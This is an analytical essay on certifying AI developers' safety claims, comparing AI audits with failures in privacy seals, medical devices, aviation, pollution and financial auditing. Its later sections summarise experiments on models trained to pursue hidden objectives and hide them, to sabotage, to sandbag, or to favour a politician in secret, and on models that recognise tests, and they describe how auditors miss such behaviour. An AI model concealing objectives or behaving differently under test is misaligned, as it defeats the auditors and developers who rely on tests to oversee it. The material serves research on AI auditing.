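A second case showed that TRUSTe's checks could fail even when it carried them out. As an approved provider under American children's privacy rules, TRUSTe had to audit its clients' services every year. New York's attorney general claimed that it scanned clients' sites for illegal tracking but left out "most or all" of the children's pages, according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017). Investigators had found prohibited tracking technology on sites belonging to Hasbro and Roblox, both former TRUSTe clients, as IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA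 safe harbor program* reports. TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle the case.

### Were sites with a seal more trustworthy?

These cases show that a certifier neglected its work, but they don't show whether its seal was misleading on average. Edelman (2009) tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* with data on about half a million popular websites.

Edelman measured how the sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each online form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived there. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared the results with the membership lists of two seal schemes, TRUSTe and the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine.

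| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites are more likely to have one than bad sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal (about 0.38% compared with 0.17%). The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

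Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. An untrustworthy site gains more from a seal than a site people already trust, and a lax certifier makes it easy to get one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require any change from a member.

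His historical data fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. However, he had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of his paper appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and the seal still be uninformative, since a site can correct its privacy policy and keep sending spam. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict spyware or the volume of email, so SiteAdvisor was testing for things TRUSTe had never certified. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's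 advisory board.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully, and its members did better overall. This is weak evidence that strict certification works, because only three of its 287 members failed, so the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2% to 3%. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine members did worse than other sites, though the difference was not statistically significant. The scheme was slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

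### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of these weaknesses. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors have a right to access all relevant data and premises. They must aim for reasonable assurance and reach a positive, positive with comments or negative conclusion on each duty. The companies have to publish the reports, with some redactions, and explain how they will respond.

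In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors gave several large platforms negative conclusions on some of their duties. This is an encouraging contrast with PwC's opinion on Facebook. Auditors are evidently willing to criticise a paying client, at least when the law sets the duties and requires a separate conclusion on each.

Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, because an opinion might contradict the regulator or affect the case, but it left readers without an independent view on some of the matters they had most reason to worry about.

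Audits can also still rely on criteria made by the company being audited. Some duties are broad, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks, and a platform must tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If the auditor adopts those benchmarks, the platform has largely set the standard for its own audit.

### Judging whether a model is anonymous

European regulators have also had to decide how to check a claim about an AI model itself. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to claim that a model trained on personal data no longer contains any. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, explains how to judge such claims.

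Under the opinion, regulators can't assume that such a model is anonymous and have to examine each case. For the model to count as anonymous, the risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it must be insignificant, and so must the risk that a user could obtain such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. The regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

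To judge whether a model is anonymous, a regulator can look at documents showing how the developer chose its data sources, what it removed, whether it used training methods that reduce memorisation, and what outside reviewers found. It can also look at tests of the model's resistance to known attacks, such as extracting training text and membership inference. However, membership inference often does no better than chance, and resistance to an attack that barely works on any model is poor evidence that this one is anonymous.

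The most useful feature for AI safety is that the developer bears the burden of proof. If the documents don't convince the regulator that the developer took effective measures, the regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, without first having to extract anyone's data. A safety certifier could likewise refuse a certificate for insufficient evidence, without proving the model dangerous.

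The method suits the anonymity claim because that claim is about what people can get out of the model. The example behaviour claim is similar, and a certifier could judge it from a comparable mix of documents and attacks. The method wouldn't settle the training claim, which is about what went into the model.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI audits could easily repeat the main mistake in Facebook's assessments, since developers in Illinois will also write the frameworks that auditors use to assess them. Gray suggests that a privacy assessor who leaves out a widely accepted principle should have to justify the omission. An AI auditor could likewise explain why the criteria don't cover, for example, agents that the company uses internally.

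Auditors also need to know about incidents, as the FTC recognised in its 2019 order. An AI auditor should ask for a complete list of serious incidents, even where the law doesn't require it, and check whether each one contradicts a statement in the framework.

Voluntary schemes such as California's risk adverse selection, because the developers that most need reassuring publicity may look for the least demanding verifier. But TRUSTe had well over a thousand members, while only a few companies develop frontier models. Regulators and large customers can examine each one, so a seal is less likely to mislead them than it was to mislead online shoppers.

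A bigger difference is that outsiders can discover a false claim about privacy more easily than one about training data. SiteAdvisor could catch a site that misused email addresses by giving it a new address and waiting for spam. Outsiders have no comparable test for whether a developer filtered its training data. Planted random markers come closest, but they can't help with hazardous papers already in circulation. Complaints, journalists and prosecutors exposed privacy certifiers' mistakes after people had suffered limited harm, whereas the first clear sign that a certificate covering biological weapons risks was wrong could be an attack.

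## What product certification shows about certifiers and who pays them

A faulty implant or airliner can injure or kill people before anyone finds out that its certificate was wrong, so the law requires checks on both before sale. The certifiers can demand documents, visit factories and order tests, which are stronger powers than most privacy auditors have. They have still missed serious dangers, partly because they depended on the manufacturer for income or expertise.

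### How the EU certifies medical devices

EU law combines process and product checks for high-risk medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body. Under the rules in force when the implants described below were on sale, the notified body had three main tasks:

- Auditing the quality system, meaning the manufacturer's written procedures for design, production and final inspection. This included a visit to the premises.
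- Examining the design dossier, the part of the technical file that describes the product and contains the evidence that it meets the legal requirements.
- Carrying out periodic inspections to check that the manufacturer still followed the approved system.

The dossier is meant to show that the design is safe, and the quality system is meant to show that every device matches that design. But a certifier can approve both without noticing that the factory uses a different material from the one in the dossier.

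### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. PIP's notified body was the German certification company TÜV Rheinland.

According to the EU Court of Justice's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder later told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV, which is much easier when inspections are announced.

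Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. TÜV had the power to ask for such documents, make unannounced visits and order tests.

The court ruled that a notified body had no general obligation to do any of this. It did have to inspect the premises, analyse the design dossier, check that the quality system would produce compliant devices, and make sure the manufacturer kept to that system. It also had a "duty to be alert", which meant taking all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

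This is a weak rule for catching fraud, because a certifier that checks very little will rarely find the evidence that obliges it to investigate further. The EU has since tightened its requirements. A European Commission recommendation, reproduced by Lexaris, set benchmarks for unannounced audits because notified bodies were interpreting the old rules differently. The current regulation requires an unannounced audit at least every five years, including tests of sample devices.

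An AI certifier could use the equivalent of Schmitt's invoices to check the example training claim. For its own business reasons, a developer keeps records such as contracts with data suppliers, storage bills and logs of the files its training computers loaded. If these don't match the filtered dataset described in the developer's safety documents, the certifier has a reason to demand the data itself.

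### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, a public agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies aircraft. It issues a type certificate when a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the safety rules. It separately approves the factory's production system, so aircraft certification also covers product and process.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check and approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

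In March 2017 the FAA granted an amended type certificate for the 737 MAX, the twelfth variation on a design it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

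The Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process in certifying the 737 MAX. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the aircraft's flight control software, until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, treats two crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

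The FAA could have had more information about MCAS than it did. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials didn't know. In a Boeing simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the simulator result but didn't report it to the agency.

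They may have had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure. The Inspector General acknowledged that the FAA had started to address such pressure, but doubted that its oversight could identify future high-risk problems. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources.

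Public certifiers can depend on a company for information even if it doesn't pay them. The FAA relied on Boeing to explain MCAS, and a government AI examiner could rely on a developer's engineers to explain a new training method. An examiner needs enough expertise to recognise what is missing from that explanation, and should be able to question the engineers without their managers present.

### The Gujarat trial

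The PIP and MAX cases don't show how much it matters who pays the certifier, because so many other things went wrong. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to commission an annual environmental audit since 1996. Auditors needed certification and could lose it for inaccurate reports, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). That was well below the cost of measuring the pollution, so some auditors probably didn't measure it.

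The researchers put about half of 473 plants into a reformed system for two years and left the others in the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings |
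| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

The reforms cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better group of auditors.

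The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits might have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

The trial can't show which part of the package worked, because every plant in the reformed system got all of it. Higher fees alone probably weren't enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. The re-checks made lying riskier. Each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check, so an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance that someone would re-measure at least one of them. The researchers also found some evidence outside the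 randomised comparison that the bonuses helped.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. India's national rules of 2025 also require random assignment, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*, and if a private auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

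The results may not carry over fully to AI. Pollution auditors measure fixed quantities by a standard method, so a second team can repeat their work within days. A second team could also repeat an AI certifier's tests of a model, but a judgement about whether managers took a warning seriously is harder to repeat. There are also far too few frontier developers for an AI trial to produce statistics like these. In both fields, though, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, and the formal safeguards in Gujarat did little to stop auditors from doing so.

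### Financial auditing and its overseer

Financial auditing instead let clients keep paying their auditors and added a public watchdog. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB, a non-profit, registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. The Act also limits the consulting that auditors can sell to their audit clients. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't.

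Evidence suggests that the inspections improved audits. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that didn't. He reported in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the accounts more. Neither study was a randomised trial, but both had a comparison group of auditors who were not subject to inspection.

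Many audits are still poor. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

Auditors can also try to cheat the overseer. Staff at KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to improve the files before the inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included this misconduct. An AI overseer should expect similar attempts and keep secret which audits it intends to repeat.

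### Private auditors under a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for frontier AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious violations. Governments would approve its standards, but as a non-profit it could pay more than a government agency and change its methods faster. Several governments could appoint its board members, so that no single government controlled it.

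One argument for private auditors is that the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Competition could also produce better methods, and a mistake by one auditor would be less likely to affect every developer. The overseer could test an auditor by giving a second one the same access and comparing their conclusions, much like the engineering colleges' checks in Gujarat.

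The most obvious objection is that an overseer can't easily make up for a market that rewards leniency. If developers choose their auditors, lenient ones may get more work, and the overseer has to catch them afterwards. The PCAOB can compare thousands of audits to learn what normal work looks like, while an AI overseer would have only a handful each year. It would also have to compete with developers and auditors for the same small group of experts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor hold no shares in the company under audit, but would let experts who disclose their shares take other roles. That compromise may be necessary while expertise is scarce, but it means the expert who best understands a problem may have a financial reason to play it down.

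Such a body would also take time to create and could be politically vulnerable. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the provision didn't survive in the Senate. Until an AI overseer exists, Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, insurers and investors will press auditors to meet voluntary standards. Privacy seals are a discouraging precedent for relying on that pressure alone.

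AVERI, which led the proposal, also has its own interests. According to Brundage, its funders include an AI insurance company and several current and former employees of frontier developers, though no donor provides most of its money.

### Examination by government

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would start with public examiners. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from August 2026, proposes federal checks on developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. One government team would test their models, and another would examine their safety practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve examines the largest banks.

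ARI would eventually let private verifiers do much of the checking on whether developers follow their safety frameworks, but it would never delegate judging whether a framework meets minimum federal standards. This seems right, since a private certifier has no mandate to decide how much risk the public should accept.

Private verifiers would enter in stages, and only in areas where a senior official certifies that enough capable ones exist:

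1. The government does all the examinations.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and one by the government.

The government would continue to do some examinations in every area, so its staff would keep the skills to check the verifiers' work. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review. Developers could still choose a friendly verifier, but a verifier that ignored problems the other examiner found would risk losing its accreditation.

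Critics doubt that governments can hire enough experts, and the FAA's experience supports them. But there are few developers, and ARI expects the volume of work to become a problem before competence does. Public bodies can also be larger than private ones. Brundage and colleagues put the UK's AISI at more than 100 technical staff, compared with roughly 21–50 people at METR and 15–20 at Apollo Research. The UK institute's American counterpart has far fewer resources, so ARI's plan would need special hiring and pay rules, perhaps like those of a national laboratory.

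Close supervision can fail too. The Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023.

Political pressure is the more serious objection. A government may favour a national champion or block a company it dislikes. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria, and proposes replacing this practice with published standards and court review of emergency orders. Brundage opposes the further step of requiring government approval before each release, which he thinks will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI".

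Because there are so few developers, starting with public examiners looks safer than waiting for a private market to mature. This would work only if the examiners had the money and technical skill to challenge the companies. A government that can't provide that money and skill would also struggle to supervise private auditors.

### Who should pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues think a ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois, is not enough on its own, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to lead to more work. They call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, but don't recommend one because the evidence is limited.

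Auditors in other fields often limit how much of their income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor whose only clients were frontier developers would need at least seven of them, paying equal fees, to keep each below 15%, which would be difficult because there are so few. The limit for AI auditors may have to be higher, or they may need other clients as well.

The simplest change is for developers to pay into a fund that a regulator runs. ARI proposes this for its private verifiers, along with regular rotation and a cap on income from any one developer. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since a 1% levy on a company with $500 million in revenue would raise $5 million, about enough for a year of AAL-3 auditing, and larger companies would need to pay a much smaller percentage.

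A fund works best if the developer also can't choose the auditor. Otherwise, the auditor still has to please the developer to be chosen again, even if someone else pays. ARI's plan has this weakness for the verifier that the developer picks. Random assignment would fix it, but an AI auditor's expertise has to match the task, so a cybersecurity specialist shouldn't judge a biology filter. A regulator could draw names at random from a list of auditors qualified in each subject. Even with only two or three names on a list, this would stop a developer from rewarding leniency with repeat business.

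Insurers could also pay for audits. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want accurate reports. But an insurer that has agreed to pay at most $100 million has little financial interest in whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

Under all of these arrangements, auditors still depend on developers for access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but a developer that dislikes its findings could refuse it access for the next one. Auditors need a legal right of access as well as independent funding.

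### Liability and insurance in place of certificates

Some people would rely less on certificates and make developers pay for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers that no auditor would think to check. Liability also suits closed training data, because the developer can use what it knows without first revealing it to anyone. If an insurer charges less to cover a model with better safeguards, the developer saves money by improving them, and its business customers have a reason to prefer safer models.

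This works best for frequent, limited harms, such as faulty software or bad medical advice, because insurers can learn from past claims. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to be more useful for the risks of deploying AI systems than for the fundamentally uncertain risks of frontier development. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, so that customers know whether they are covered.

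Liability is a poor deterrent for the largest disasters. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected cost to society is $10 billion a year. But a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $500 million a year, or 5% of the total. It would have little reason to spend more than $500 million a year on prevention. Victims may also struggle to prove that a biological attack would not have succeeded without a particular model.

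The victims of PIP's implants faced the same limit. Women sued the certifier, TÜV, partly because the manufacturer had become insolvent. The Court of Justice left the certifier's liability to national law, and Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* predicted that the outcome would vary by country, as it did. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court held TÜV liable to other women in 2021.

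Making AI auditors liable for careless work would give them a reason to check more thoroughly. But auditors are usually much smaller than developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that they may turn down the riskiest models if one lawsuit could bankrupt them. They suggest narrow legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as at least one of the two parties, developer or auditor, remains liable. ARI would relax auditors' liability only while government examiners check the same risks, and would give developers no immunity for passing an audit.

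That arrangement is better than the legal protection California first considered for certified developers, because injured people could still sue, and the auditor's records might help them show what the company knew before the release.

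## What changes when the certified product is a trained model

An aircraft part has a specification. Engineers choose its alloy and thickness, calculate the load at which it will bend, and test samples to check the calculation. Aircraft software can still behave unexpectedly, as MCAS did, but investigators could trace MCAS's behaviour to a faulty sensor reading and a rule that engineers had written.

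A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote down, and even the developer has to test the model to find out what it does. A certifier without the training data has to rely on the finished model, or the records of how it was made, to reveal what matters. Experiments since 2025 suggest that these often don't, but also that the data can be a poor guide to the model.

### Looking for a hidden objective

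*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. In reinforcement learning, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, which a model in training can learn to exploit.

Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this deliberately. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and finally not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited biases that this training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a set of specific habits.

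Four teams, who knew neither the objective nor how the model had learned it, then had three days to investigate. Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They studied the model's internal activity, tried to elicit behavior that would reveal the objective, and searched the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read the answers, did not find the objective.

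This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data matter more, because the three successful teams had both. Only one team had neither. The training data also contained documents that described the biases outright, so a team could search it and find something close to a written explanation. A real developer's dataset would seldom contain such direct descriptions of a model's flaws.

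In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI investigator playing the same game found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The investigator may do worse on other models, because the researchers had used the same game to develop it.

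Training a model to conceal its objective can make the objective harder for an auditor to find. In the original experiment, two unusual ways of prompting the model produced revealing answers in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. At the higher rate, 25 attempts would give an auditor a 95% chance of at least one clue. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment with an open model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After they trained the model to conceal its objective, both rates fell almost to zero.

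The copy did contain an internal trace of its training. One pattern of activity appeared both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents that had taught it about the biases. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they weren't sure finding it would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

### What later auditing games found

Two experiments from early 2026 show how much an audit's result depends on the model's training. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. A human auditor had two hours and about 2,100 test transcripts from an automated agent to tell them from two harmless models, and identified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating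 behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost these findings when it combined thousands of results.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. The investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might use the same tools better.

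Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The groups differed mainly in how the researchers had trained the models to adopt a behavior and conceal it. An auditor who finds nothing has to know how likely the search was to succeed, and that depends on training the auditor can't see.

Auditors can also wrongly flag harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK's AISI and its partners tried to identify models that concealed their abilities during tests. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly. They missed one that was underperforming and flagged all three harmless ones. When they could train the models themselves, they got two right. The study tested a single team on models that colleagues had designed to fool it, so the result is weak evidence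 of the usual error rate. Still, a certifier who relied on such evidence could deny certificates to honest developers and miss a dishonest one.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that a fixed set of black-box techniques never exposed models that secretly favoured a politician unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about. A check of the training data did flag bad examples, though the numbers were small.

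These experiments are discouraging for the example training claim. The auditors often missed what they were looking for, even though it affected the model's behaviour. A certifier checking from the outside whether a few thousand biology papers had got past a filter would usually have a weaker signal.

### When the data looks harmless

Reading the data has limits too, because harmless-looking data can change a model in ways no reader would expect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numerical and trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, compared with more than 60% for the student.

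The same thing happened with harmful tendencies, which is more worrying. An auditor who read all the students' training data would have seen only numbers. The researchers had removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but a student could still pick up its teacher's bad behaviour.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes later versions of the experiment that use more varied data. Human readers and AI judges still find little or no trace of the bias in the training examples. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, note that in earlier tests, no filter or other check on the data reliably removed or detected such a bias, even when the checker knew what to look for.

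The researchers' own method does better by comparing the suspect answers with clean ones and looking for topics that the difference resembles. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when they knew which model had generated the data and 0.46 when they didn't. An auditor should therefore ask where synthetic data came from as well as what it contains. This matters more as developers train on more of it.

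It isn't yet clear how far these results apply to frontier training. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results on its models. The experiments also mostly concern preferences and attitudes. They give no reason to think that a model could learn how to grow a pathogen from lists of numbers, so a filter for hazardous biology is still worth checking.

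### When narrow training has broad effects

Data with one visible flaw can also harm the model in a different way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The data contained no other harmful material. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including some answers that said AI should enslave humans.

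The researchers then changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code in the answers stayed the same, but the broader misbehaviour almost disappeared. An auditor who counted only insecure programs would have given both datasets the same score.

Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material with 168 questions outside those subjects, each asked eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, and two models with the same rate may misbehave in completely different ways. A certifier therefore can't apply a rate from one published experiment to another company's model.

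A process audit could easily miss this problem too. The records might accurately show that an engineer chose the dataset, a reviewer approved it and the training run followed the plan. The company would still need to test the resulting model on subjects unrelated to its new training data. An auditor can check that the company ran those tests, which is more useful than confirming that someone approved the dataset.

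### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit.

A product can pass certification by behaving differently during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software detected official laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls up. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

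The official laboratory test measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars accurately. It failed because the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, and more tests of the same kind would have produced the same misleading result. American rules required manufacturers to disclose software that altered the emission controls, but Volkswagen hid its software. The EU later added road tests to its approval process.

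Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, and investigators could eventually examine it. A model could learn to behave better in tests without anyone at the company intending it, so investigators might find nothing in interviews or source code. The 13% figure is not an estimate of how many test results are wrong, because a model can mention a test without behaving differently as a result, and it may notice a test without mentioning it.

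The closest equivalent to a road test is a sample of real use. A certifier could use software to grade conversations from customers who consent, then compare the failure rate with the rate in the certification test. A large difference would be a good reason to suspend the certificate. This would work reasonably well for common failures, but requests for help with biological weapons are probably far too rare for an ordinary sample to include many.

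### Change after certification

Even an accurate certificate can soon describe a product that no longer exists. A developer can change a model's behaviour by training a new version, but also without touching the weights:

- It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation.
- It can connect the model to tools, such as web search or software that runs code.
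- It can change the safeguards that screen requests and answers.

Small adjustments to safeguards can have large effects. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of hazardous requests, and the developer loosens it because customers complain about false alarms. If it now blocks 95%, five times as many hazardous requests get through, even though the model has not changed.

A certificate can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Someone may publish a new way around the safeguards, or customers may connect the model to equipment that the certifier never considered.

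Brundage and colleagues propose different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would continuously monitor what changes quickly, such as the model's answers and settings. This is more sensible than one annual expiry date, because a new model needs review sooner than that and a stable approval process can wait longer.

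### The FDA's approach to planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers want to improve their software after approval, but a new application for every improvement would be slow. Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

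The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will make and test each one, including the data it will use, how it will retrain the software and the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

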